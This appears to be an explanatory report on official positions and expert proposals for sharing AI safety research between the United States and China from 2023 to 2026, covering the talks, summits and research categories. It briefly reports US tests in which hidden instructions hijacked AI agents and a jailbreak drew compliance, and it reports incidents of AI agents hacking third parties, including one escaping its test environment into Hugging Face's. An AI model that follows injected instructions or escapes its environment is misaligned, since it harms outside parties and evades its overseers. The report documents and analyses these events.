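# Official positions and expert proposals on sharing AI safety research with China, 2023 to 2026

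## What would count as sharing AI safety research with China?

AI safety research is work on making artificial intelligence systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, and on measuring how dangerous they are. The United States and China lead in building these systems, and each treats the other as its main rival. Both nonetheless signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for international cooperation on AI risks, at the first international AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023. Since then, officials, scientists, think tanks and AI companies have argued over whether the United States and its allies should share safety research with China. Supporters point out that an accident or a misused model in one country can hurt people in the other. Opponents worry that safety research also makes AI systems more powerful, or that joint work would expose secrets.

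"Sharing" can mean a government warning a rival about a dangerous malfunction, or a company publishing a training method that the rival can then use. A person can reasonably support the warning and oppose publishing the method.

### The kinds of safety research

Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. One standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF makes a chatbot less likely to help with a crime, and it also makes the chatbot a better product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses RLHF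 as its example of what is often called capability spillover, a gain in an AI system's power that comes as a side effect of safety research.

Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, reported on tests of fifteen Chinese code-writing models. It rated two of them high risk, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. One worry was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model. Sharing an evaluation might mean passing on the scores, the test questions, or the prompting techniques that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. The prompting techniques are especially sensitive because a rival can use them to get better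 performance from its own models.

Interpretability research studies how a model's internal workings produce its answers. A researcher might find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a prompt mentions a toxin, then switch the pattern off to see whether the model still refuses to help. Chinese policy documents tend to use the term "explainability". AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, noted in its review of 2024 that a Chinese governance framework had called for more research on explainability.

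A risk-management framework sets out in advance what a developer will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published one in July 2025. It has "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for extra safeguards, and "red lines", beyond which a developer may have to stop developing a model or withhold it from the public. One red line is a model that makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. The framework is public, so it is also an example of safety research shared from China with other countries.

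Verification covers technical ways to check a claim about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a training run used. It is easy to confuse with evaluation. In an example Bucknall and colleagues borrow, finding out what data a model learned from is an assessment, while confirming or refuting a developer's claim that the model learned from a particular dataset is verification. Arms control depends on such checks, and an agreement between states to limit AI training would need them too.

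Incident information is the simplest kind to describe, since it covers what went wrong, when, and how badly, but it is harder to standardize. Guidelines that a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2025 sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Governments that want to warn each other about incidents first have to agree on what counts as one, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition as a starting point.

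Even within one kind of work, some details are safer to share than others. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposed that American and Chinese experts exchange advice on how to organize red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Under their proposal, neither side would share specialist biological knowledge or the prompts it uses to get sensitive data out of a model.

### The ways of sharing

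Open publication shares research without any agreement. When a laboratory posts a paper or releases free testing software, Chinese researchers can get it at the same time as everyone else. Conferences are part of this system, and politics has begun to disrupt them. In spring 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, announced a sanctions rule that appeared to shut out some Chinese institutions. It reversed the rule four days later and apologized, blaming a miscommunication with its lawyers. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), CAST, an influential Chinese science organization, still refused to count papers at NeurIPS 2026 as academic achievements when it assesses scientists.

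Governments exchange information in official talks, which diplomats call Track 1. The participants are seldom safety researchers. At the first US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and China's technology ministries and internet regulator had supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts, and want to keep the talks to a modest exchange of technical best practices, with export controls off the agenda.

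Unofficial dialogues, known as Track 2, bring together scholars, scientists and former officials. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at which Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint statements since 2023. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a smaller meeting in March 2026, when researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how each country regulates the most advanced AI. Participants in these dialogues can speak more freely and in more technical detail than officials can, but their agreements don't bind any government or company.

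Joint research usually ends in a paper with authors from both countries. Joint testing involves more sharing, since one side may need access to the other's models and test systems. For example, the American and British safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024. The examples of joint testing that Bucknall and colleagues give all come from the United States and its partners, and none involve China.

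Companies can also contact each other privately, for example to warn a competitor about a weakness that affects both their models. Outsiders rarely see such contacts. Most publicly known corporate ties are commercial. Microsoft, for example, opened the laboratory Microsoft Research Asia in China in 1998. A team there introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a major advance in AI capabilities rather than safety.

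### Coordination and collaboration

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. In coordination, several parties acknowledge a shared view or agree to pursue common goals separately and in parallel. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed their intent to guide AI toward good uses but were not required to do anything together. In collaboration, the parties pursue a shared goal jointly, and the example given is the joint testing by the American and British institutes.

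The distinction between coordination and collaboration helps tell apart proposals that sound alike. In *AI Safety in China*, one Chinese scholar recommends "joint or parallel scenario exercises" on AI risks. Parallel exercises are coordination, because each country runs its own and perhaps compares results afterwards. Running an exercise jointly is collaboration, and would teach each country a good deal about how the other responds in a crisis.

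One-way transfers fit the two definitions less well. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues count this as cooperation, although the two countries neither built anything together nor declared a common goal. A company that publishes an alignment method for anyone to use does something similar, and much of the argument about China concerns such transfers.

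The United States and China have already collaborated in a limited way, as two of about thirty countries that took part in the international scientific report on AI safety. The report, whose interim version came out in May 2024, reviewed existing research, so neither country had to reveal anything new.

### Who could give, and who could receive

The obvious official body on the American side is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute. Both could share evaluation methods and test results, but the companies that train the leading models hold much of the practical knowledge about aligning them. A government therefore often does not own the alignment methods it might promise to share. The Carnegie analysts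 advise Washington to work closely with developers even before talks on testing, so that officials do not accidentally give away trade secrets.

China has no single equivalent. At the end of 2024 it had no national AI safety institute, as AI Safety in China observed, though the city governments of Shanghai and Beijing had set up laboratories of their own and several state-backed groups were running safety evaluations. Four organizations come up most often as possible partners:

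- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a nonprofit research laboratory, and the most likely of the four to trade technical methods.
- CAICT, which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tests models and is close to regulators.
- Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on safety frameworks and explains Chinese developments to foreign readers.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association links existing institutions. China Focus calls it the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, and credits its launch to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

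Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and for skill at cyberattacks, but it has not published the results.

US export controls limit what these bodies can exchange by restricting the sale or transfer of chips, equipment, software or technical knowledge to other countries. The best-known controls curb Chinese access to the most advanced AI chips. Before working with a foreign partner, academics may have to check the partner against sanctions lists and the research subject against the Commerce Control List, which includes items such as encryption software.

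### How often researchers already work together

American and Chinese researchers already write safety papers together. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American safety researchers, and has remained the largest since. Even so, a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

The figures come from the Country Activity Tracker of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their series ends before most of the events that now shape the debate. They also counted a paper once for each foreign country represented among its authors, so a paper with Chinese and British co-authors appears twice.

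ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes several limits of the data. A machine-learning model identifies the safety papers using a very broad definition, and it sometimes makes mistakes. The collection covers only articles with English titles and abstracts, so it misses work published solely in Chinese. Some articles also lack information about where their authors work. Country labels are based on an author's employer, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American.

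A newer count exists, but only for each country's total output. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* extended the data through 2024 in August 2026, and ETO's *AI safety* page now gives these figures:

| Safety articles, 2019–2024 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with at least one author in the country | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Share of all safety articles | 21% | 12% |
| Growth over the period | 66% | 365% |
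| Share of the most-cited articles | 30% | 16% |

Chinese output is growing much faster from a smaller base, and Tsinghua University now ranks second in the world by number of safety articles, behind Carnegie Mellon. This weakens the idea that sharing means America giving research to a country with little to offer in return. The page doesn't count papers with authors from both countries, so it doesn't show whether joint work has grown or shrunk since 2022.

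Evidence from neighboring fields is only suggestive. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on bias in AI, counted 13 joint US–China papers, compared with 29 for the United States and Britain, 17 for the United States and Canada, and 14 for the United States and Germany. China's first place in the ETO data may therefore depend on how broadly one defines safety. Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, which covers all kinds of AI research, found US–China collaboration in 141 papers, or just under 3 percent. The share was almost the same the year before, at 134 of 4,497 papers.

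All these counts measure published work, which others can read too. They show that many researchers in the two countries know and trust each other well enough to write together, but not whether anyone has shared an unpublished method.

### What officials mean by cooperation

Governments that announce cooperation on AI safety have usually agreed to talk. After the Geneva meeting of May 2024, China's State Council reported an "exchange of views" on AI's risks and how to govern it. A year later, Chinese and British officials held a dialogue, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs spoke of "mutual learning, and practical cooperation".

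The September 2026 agreement between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping uses much the same language. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and open a channel for warnings about incidents. Beijing confirmed both points in nearly identical words but kept the term AI. Neither government promised in that passage to share an alignment method, a set of test questions or an interpretability tool. The incident channel comes closest to sharing technical knowledge, but a government could report that a model had escaped from its test environment without explaining how its own engineers contain other models.

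## What did the Biden administration offer China, and what did it hold back?

The practice of discussing AI safety with China without agreeing to share methods dates from Joe Biden's presidency. Between November 2023 and January 2025, his administration held the first official US–China talks on AI, co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on AI at the United Nations, and got Xi Jinping to affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. During that period it also built up a government institute for the science of AI safety, but limited the institute's technical partnerships to friendly countries.

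### An agreement to hold talks

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023, two weeks after their governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) contains one sentence on AI, in which the two leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and to improve AI safety through government talks. Later in the readout, Biden promised to keep preventing China from using advanced American technology against US national security. His administration kept both positions until it left office.

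Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported an agreement to set up talks on AI but did not mention risk or safety. The Carnegie Endowment found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one, and noted that the form and substance of the talks remained unclear.

Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, gave the first idea of what the talks might cover. In January 2024 she told the Financial Times that the two countries would work together to lessen AI's risks and assess its capabilities. When asked at Davos how they might cooperate on AI regulation, she said it would be "extremely constructive" to work out how to assess whether a model is effective, safe and trustworthy, according to Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024). That is a technical problem for evaluation research, but she did not say that the United States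 would give China any of its tests.

Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI at Carnegie, told Axios that neither side really understood the testing and certification systems the other was developing. He thought they could work together on standard tests for powerful models before release. But Chinese rules on chatbots cover political content as well as physical dangers, and he did not expect the United States to help Beijing test its censorship. He suggested a symbolic promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control as a first step. The two presidents made such a promise nine months later.

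### The Geneva talks

The AI talks were slow to start. At Woodside, the two countries had also reached agreements on military communication and fentanyl. Their top generals spoke by telephone in December, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi did not agree to hold the first formal meeting on AI until April 2024.

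Martina and Hunnicutt, in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, quoted a senior American official who briefed reporters the day before the talks. The official said the talks were not meant to promote "any form of technical collaboration" or joint frontier research, meaning work on the most advanced systems, and that American technology protection policies were not up for negotiation. The official made no exception for safety research. This is the plainest statement of what the administration held back, although it came from an unnamed official and concerned only these talks, not all contact with China.

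The two sides instead planned to discuss how each defines "risk" and "safety", explain their domestic rules and exchange views on international governance, according to Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*. Officials expected no joint statement. Definitions were a useful subject because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official who raises AI *anquan* may have in mind a model that escapes control, a data leak or forbidden political content.

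The delegations met on May 14, 2024. The White House then published its summary, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and the Chinese Foreign Ministry published its own, which Geopolitechs translated.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
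| Also present | Commerce Department | Ministries for science and for industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | US "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| Wider aim | Global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A leading role for the United Nations, and widely accepted global standards |

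Neither summary mentions a shared test, a research project or a date for the next meeting. The Commerce Department housed both the US AI Safety Institute and the bureau that enforces export controls, and the White House did not specify which of them had sent people.

China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the Chinese side pressed for looser limits on technology transfer and proposed joint AI research and development projects. Neither government's summary mentions the proposal, and such projects could have made AI systems more powerful as easily as safer. If the account is right, China asked in Geneva for the kind of collaboration that the American official had ruled out the day before.

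### Why no second round followed

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Wang Yi near Beijing in late August 2024. They agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*. No second round took place before Biden left office five months later. The talks had still not resumed in May 2026, when *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) urged the two governments to restart them.

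Later explanations disagree about who took part. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the technical experts Washington sent and the political and foreign policy officials Beijing sent, and say the conversation drifted into trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both sides lacked technical expertise. Generalist diplomats and security officials ran the channel, so no agency with the skill to test advanced models had a stake in continuing it when the American administration changed.

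The official lists fit the Asia Society's account better. Chhabra and Center held policy posts, and China sent officials from its science and industry ministries as well as diplomats. MacCarthy and Schonander also describe the Geneva meeting as being about military uses of AI, but both governments reported a broad discussion of risks and governance and mentioned no military topic. However, the lists name few people below the heads of delegation, so either side may have included technical experts.

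The disagreement over chips probably did as much harm as the choice of delegates. Chinese officials wanted to discuss American restrictions, but American officials had announced beforehand that they would not bargain over them. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that Geneva produced no significant results. He says the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work, but he doesn't list them.

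### The statement on nuclear weapons

The administration reached its most concrete agreement with China on AI at Biden's last meeting with Xi, in Lima on November 16, 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that both leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

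That sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan explains that Chinese officials are inherently skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so agreeing to it would put Beijing visibly at odds with Moscow.

The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves open how far AI may inform that decision, for instance by analyzing warnings of an incoming attack. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, describe it as an agreement to limit the use of AI in nuclear control systems, which is broader than what the two leaders said. The readout doesn't define human control or provide a way to verify that either side maintains it. Neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. According to MacCarthy and Schonander,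 each side wanted the policy for its own reasons, so the negotiators settled the timing and setting of the announcement. Three weeks earlier, a US framework had already barred government agencies from using AI to remove humans from steps critical to a president's nuclear decisions.

In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about the longer-term danger of two nuclear powers with advanced AI that could agree on almost nothing in either field. He called the principle a place to start, declined to predict further steps, and said he had no assurance that Donald Trump's incoming administration would carry it out.

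Washington gave Beijing no technology in Lima, so the statement issued there resembles the Cold War transfer of permissive action links to the Soviet Union only in its subject. Xi objected to American chip controls at the same meeting, and Sullivan said he would urge the next administration to keep them.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments found it easier to support each other at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-drafted resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure, which the United States co-sponsored. Both resolutions passed without a vote. They are not binding and do not apply to military AI.

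The American resolution comes closer to safety research because it encourages governments to support testing AI systems and managing their risks, including before the systems are put into use. The Chinese resolution deals mainly with access. It calls for more help to poorer countries and for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. Washington could co-sponsor the Chinese resolution and keep its chip controls because the resolution created no duty to supply anything. In Lima, the White House listed the two countries' co-sponsorship of each other's resolutions as a sign of progress. The co-sponsorship showed that they could agree on general wording, but it did not oblige either country to show the other how it tests AI models.

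### A safety institute for allies

A week after Geneva, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published a strategy for the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The strategy aimed to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practices, and support the institutions and coordination that the work required. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) quotes the institute's hope that best practices would be "globally adopted to the greatest extent possible". Taken literally, that includes China, which develops some of the world's most advanced systems.

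Raimondo pursued the goal through allies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* announced an international network of safety institutes that would build on existing American partnerships with Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European Union. She wanted the rules on AI to be "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". Her argument was about who should set standards, and it would have excluded China even from work with no risk of leaking secrets.

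In July 2024, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024) that the network's members would share research, move toward common practices for testing models and reducing risks, and perhaps test some models together, especially open-source ones. She wanted the network to allow in-depth technical conversation between "trusted allies and partners". The administration was seeking the same technical collaboration with allies that it had ruled out with China two months earlier.

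Officials did not entirely rule out the attendance of Chinese scientists. In September 2024, two months before the network's first meeting, Raimondo said that the organizers were still working out who else might come "in terms of scientists", according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*. She added that all countries should be able to work together to prevent the use of AI in nuclear weapons and bioterrorism, but she did not pair this with an offer of joint testing. When the meeting took place, TIME described China's absence from the network as notable.

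RAND did not consider China's lack of a national AI safety institute a serious obstacle, since senior staff at some Chinese institutions doing similar work had spoken in favor of international cooperation. The American institute could have approached one of these institutions if the administration had wanted it to.

Chinese developers could still read some of the institute's work. In July 2024 it published draft guidance on how developers can prevent deliberate misuse of their models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, and invited comments for 45 days. Biden's executive order on AI also required companies that trained models above a certain amount of computing power to report their red-team testing to the government, but Kelly told CSIS that the government would keep this information confidential. Evidence about what a specific American model could do, and how testers had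 found out, therefore stayed with the company and the government.

### Two documents from the last months

On October 24, 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. In it, he made the safety institute the government's main point of contact for companies that volunteer their models for testing, and he told intelligence agencies to pay more attention to foreign efforts to steal American AI technology. He also gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy on international AI norms, including guidance on engaging with competitors. The deadline fell in February 2025, a month after he left office, so any official guidance on which safety work competitors might receive was left to the Trump administration.

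The second document dealt with scientific cooperation in general. The US–China Science and Technology Agreement, first signed in 1979, gives government agencies in the two countries a framework for joint research. It lapsed in August 2024, and on December 13 the two governments renewed it for five years. The State Department said the new version covers only basic research and does not support the development of critical and emerging technologies. The US government's official list of such technologies includes AI and, under that heading, technologies for making AI safer.

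The agreement might still cover a basic study of how neural networks work, but almost certainly not a joint government project to build tests or safeguards for advanced models. The limit applies to cooperation between government agencies, so university researchers in the two countries could keep writing safety papers together.

### Did any official propose sharing technical methods?

Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador at large for cyberspace and digital policy, may have come closest when he spoke about the dialogue with China at an event in Washington in June 2024. China-US Focus's account of the event gives "how they are aligning frontier AI systems with human values" as an example of what the two governments could exchange information about.

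In referring to an exchange about alignment, Fick more likely meant that officials could explain how they get companies to align their models than that they could discuss training methods. The passage goes on to compare voluntary commitments by American developers with China's more regulatory approach, and the wording is the article's and may not be Fick's own. The same article predicted that American officials would keep resisting joint technical projects.

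Prabhakar had suggested assessment as a common problem, and Fick apparently suggested alignment as a topic. Neither publicly offered China a training method, a set of test questions or access to a model, and no agreement from these fourteen months provides for any of them. The administration was willing to tell Beijing what worried it, compare definitions of risk and affirm principles that both countries already accepted. A year after leaving office, Sullivan called for sustained, senior-level diplomacy with China on AI risks but still did not propose sharing safety methods.

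## What has the Trump administration agreed to discuss with China?

Donald Trump's administration at first played down AI safety and treated Chinese AI mainly as a threat. By the end of November 2026, it had held AI talks with Beijing, agreed to set up a channel for incident warnings, and announced that it expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models. That comparison would go further than anything Biden's officials publicly offered China. So far it is only an American expectation, and official Chinese accounts of the September and November summits do not mention it.

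### 2025: tests of Chinese models, but no talks

Vice President JD Vance said at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, a successor to the Bletchley meeting, that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. He also warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. The US government later declined to endorse the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, although American and Chinese experts had both worked on the first edition.

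In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The center kept the job of testing models with their developers. Lutnick also told it to assess adversaries' AI systems and to resist foreign regulation that burdens American companies.

The White House published its AI Action Plan the following month. The plan directed American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that write AI rules and standards, and it called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls. It also directed the Commerce Department to test advanced Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The plan backed research on interpretability, AI control and robustness, so the administration still had a safety research program, though it now described much of the work in terms of national security. The plan did not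 propose sharing any of this research with China or resuming the Geneva talks.

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September 2025. In one set of tests, the testers gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on American models. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives.

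CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to test its models, because they are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run their trained parameters. The results were also public, so DeepSeek's engineers could learn that their agents were easy to hijack. This was a small, one-way transfer of safety information, but a developer can't learn from a score how to fix the weakness.

The test of political narratives makes CAISI a more awkward partner for Beijing. In 2024, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie doubted that Americans would help China test models for political content. A year later, the US government was testing Chinese models for political content, and Lutnick presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI.

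### Why AI returned to the agenda

For most of Trump's first year back in office, AI negotiations with China were about chips and computing power, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* But on April 24, 2026, a Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, and that the two sides would discuss safety and threats from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals.

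Geopolitechs credits much of the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds weaknesses in software and can quickly write working attacks on them. Anthropic at first gave access only to its own researchers, a few partners and vetted security specialists. American estimates at the time put the best Chinese models six to twelve months behind the leading American ones, and CAISI reportedly put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. If those estimates were right, a Chinese company would soon have a comparable model and might release it for anyone to download.

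That prospect gave Washington two reasons to talk. Restricting access to American models would do little good if criminals could get the same abilities from a Chinese one. And if the US government began reviewing models before release, American companies would lose time to Chinese competitors unless China did something similar. Both are reasons to want China to adopt safeguards, which doesn't require the United States to share the technical means of building them, though a country without those means may have trouble adopting them.

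Some Chinese experts told Geopolitechs that joint evaluations could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese AI companies. The concern is strongest for "white-box" testing, in which testers can inspect a model's parameters, code or training data. "Black-box" testing, in which testers see only the model's answers, reveals less but makes it harder to verify a promise about the model.

Comments by former American officials give some support to the Chinese suspicion. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that several of them argued in July that AI safety talks serve American security because they offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official could reasonably decide to say little in the talks for that reason.

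### The May summit in Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described the wider aim as "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and announced that Xi would visit Washington in the fall. Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure what the new channels would deliver.

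Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun commented on the agreement in broad terms, saying the two countries needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. He mentioned development first, whereas the American interest was in risks.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the administration's economic dealings with China and is one of its main officials on AI policy, told the Economic Club of New York in June that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He ranked that risk above safety and job losses. He also said the Chinese were willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead."

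Chinese commentators, by contrast, said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reported in July. Each explanation favors the side that gives it, and neither can be checked from public evidence. If American leverage depends on a technical lead, as Bessent's explanation implies, sharing a safety method that also improves Chinese models would reduce some of that leverage. On Bessent's reasoning, Washington could compare testing procedures with China but would have to be wary of sharing alignment methods such as RLHF.

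### The incidents of July

The case for an incident channel became easier to make in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked third parties. OpenAI's model was an agent, meaning it could carry out a series of actions by itself. During a test it reportedly escaped into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

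Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped Americans contain an AI incident. Xiao takes this as evidence that countries need each other when AI fails unexpectedly. But the Americans needed no agreement between governments to use the model, because it was already free to download. The episode therefore supports the case for open release at least as much as the case for official cooperation.

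The incident is also a hard case for the channel that the two governments later agreed to create, because it is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about it. The agent came from one company based in the United States and intruded on another. Washington would have had to report an embarrassing failure inside a leading laboratory if the rule covered any loss of control, but not if it covered only damage across borders.

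Relations meanwhile worsened. Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, revived American accusations that Chinese firms copied abilities from American models. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) noted in May that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already alleged "industrial-scale" theft in a White House memo. Xiao records that Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies and that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. China's national vulnerability database then reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba barred its staff from using the model.

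The report about Claude could have been a model for sharing safety information, since publicly reporting a flaw lets the developer fix it. But it appeared during a dispute over sanctions and read more like an accusation. The two governments had no private channel for passing on such a finding and asking for an explanation.

### The first talks, in New York

Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, four days before Trump was due to receive Xi. They discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that Bessent called the meeting "very successful."

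China's commerce ministry described the session as the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism," according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Security officials and diplomats had led the earlier talks in Geneva. The New York session was instead part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, which also covered tariff cuts and new boards for trade and investment.

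Including AI in the trade talks gives it regular meetings and the attention of officials who can reach both leaders. It also makes AI harder to separate from tariffs and from the chip dispute that had hampered the Geneva talks. The commerce ministry did not say who attended the AI session, so it is unclear whether either country brought people who test AI models professionally.

Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said the two countries had left specific issues for November because the schedule was tight. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of China's state broadcaster, published the remark in an October post titled *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What China and the US will discuss in November's AI dialogue").

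### What the Washington summit created

Xi's state visit ran from September 23 to 25. The White House then announced the SI Dialogue and the incident channel, and Beijing confirmed both. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had focused on the channel in the talks before the summit, and that some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone."

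The two announcements differ in small ways. The American text promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Chinese statements kept using "AI," in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and in accounts of Xi's later remarks in Shenzhen. If the governments dispute whether they settled on a term, they will probably find it harder to define a "serious incident."

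The two sides also said they would sign a memorandum on preventing and managing crises between their militaries. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the new stability outlast the two leaders' friendship, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The AI channel fits that description, since it is a tool for managing crises. One government could use it to tell the other that a cyberattack was an accident and not an act of war.

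At the time of the agreement, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He did not present the agreement as a step toward regulation.

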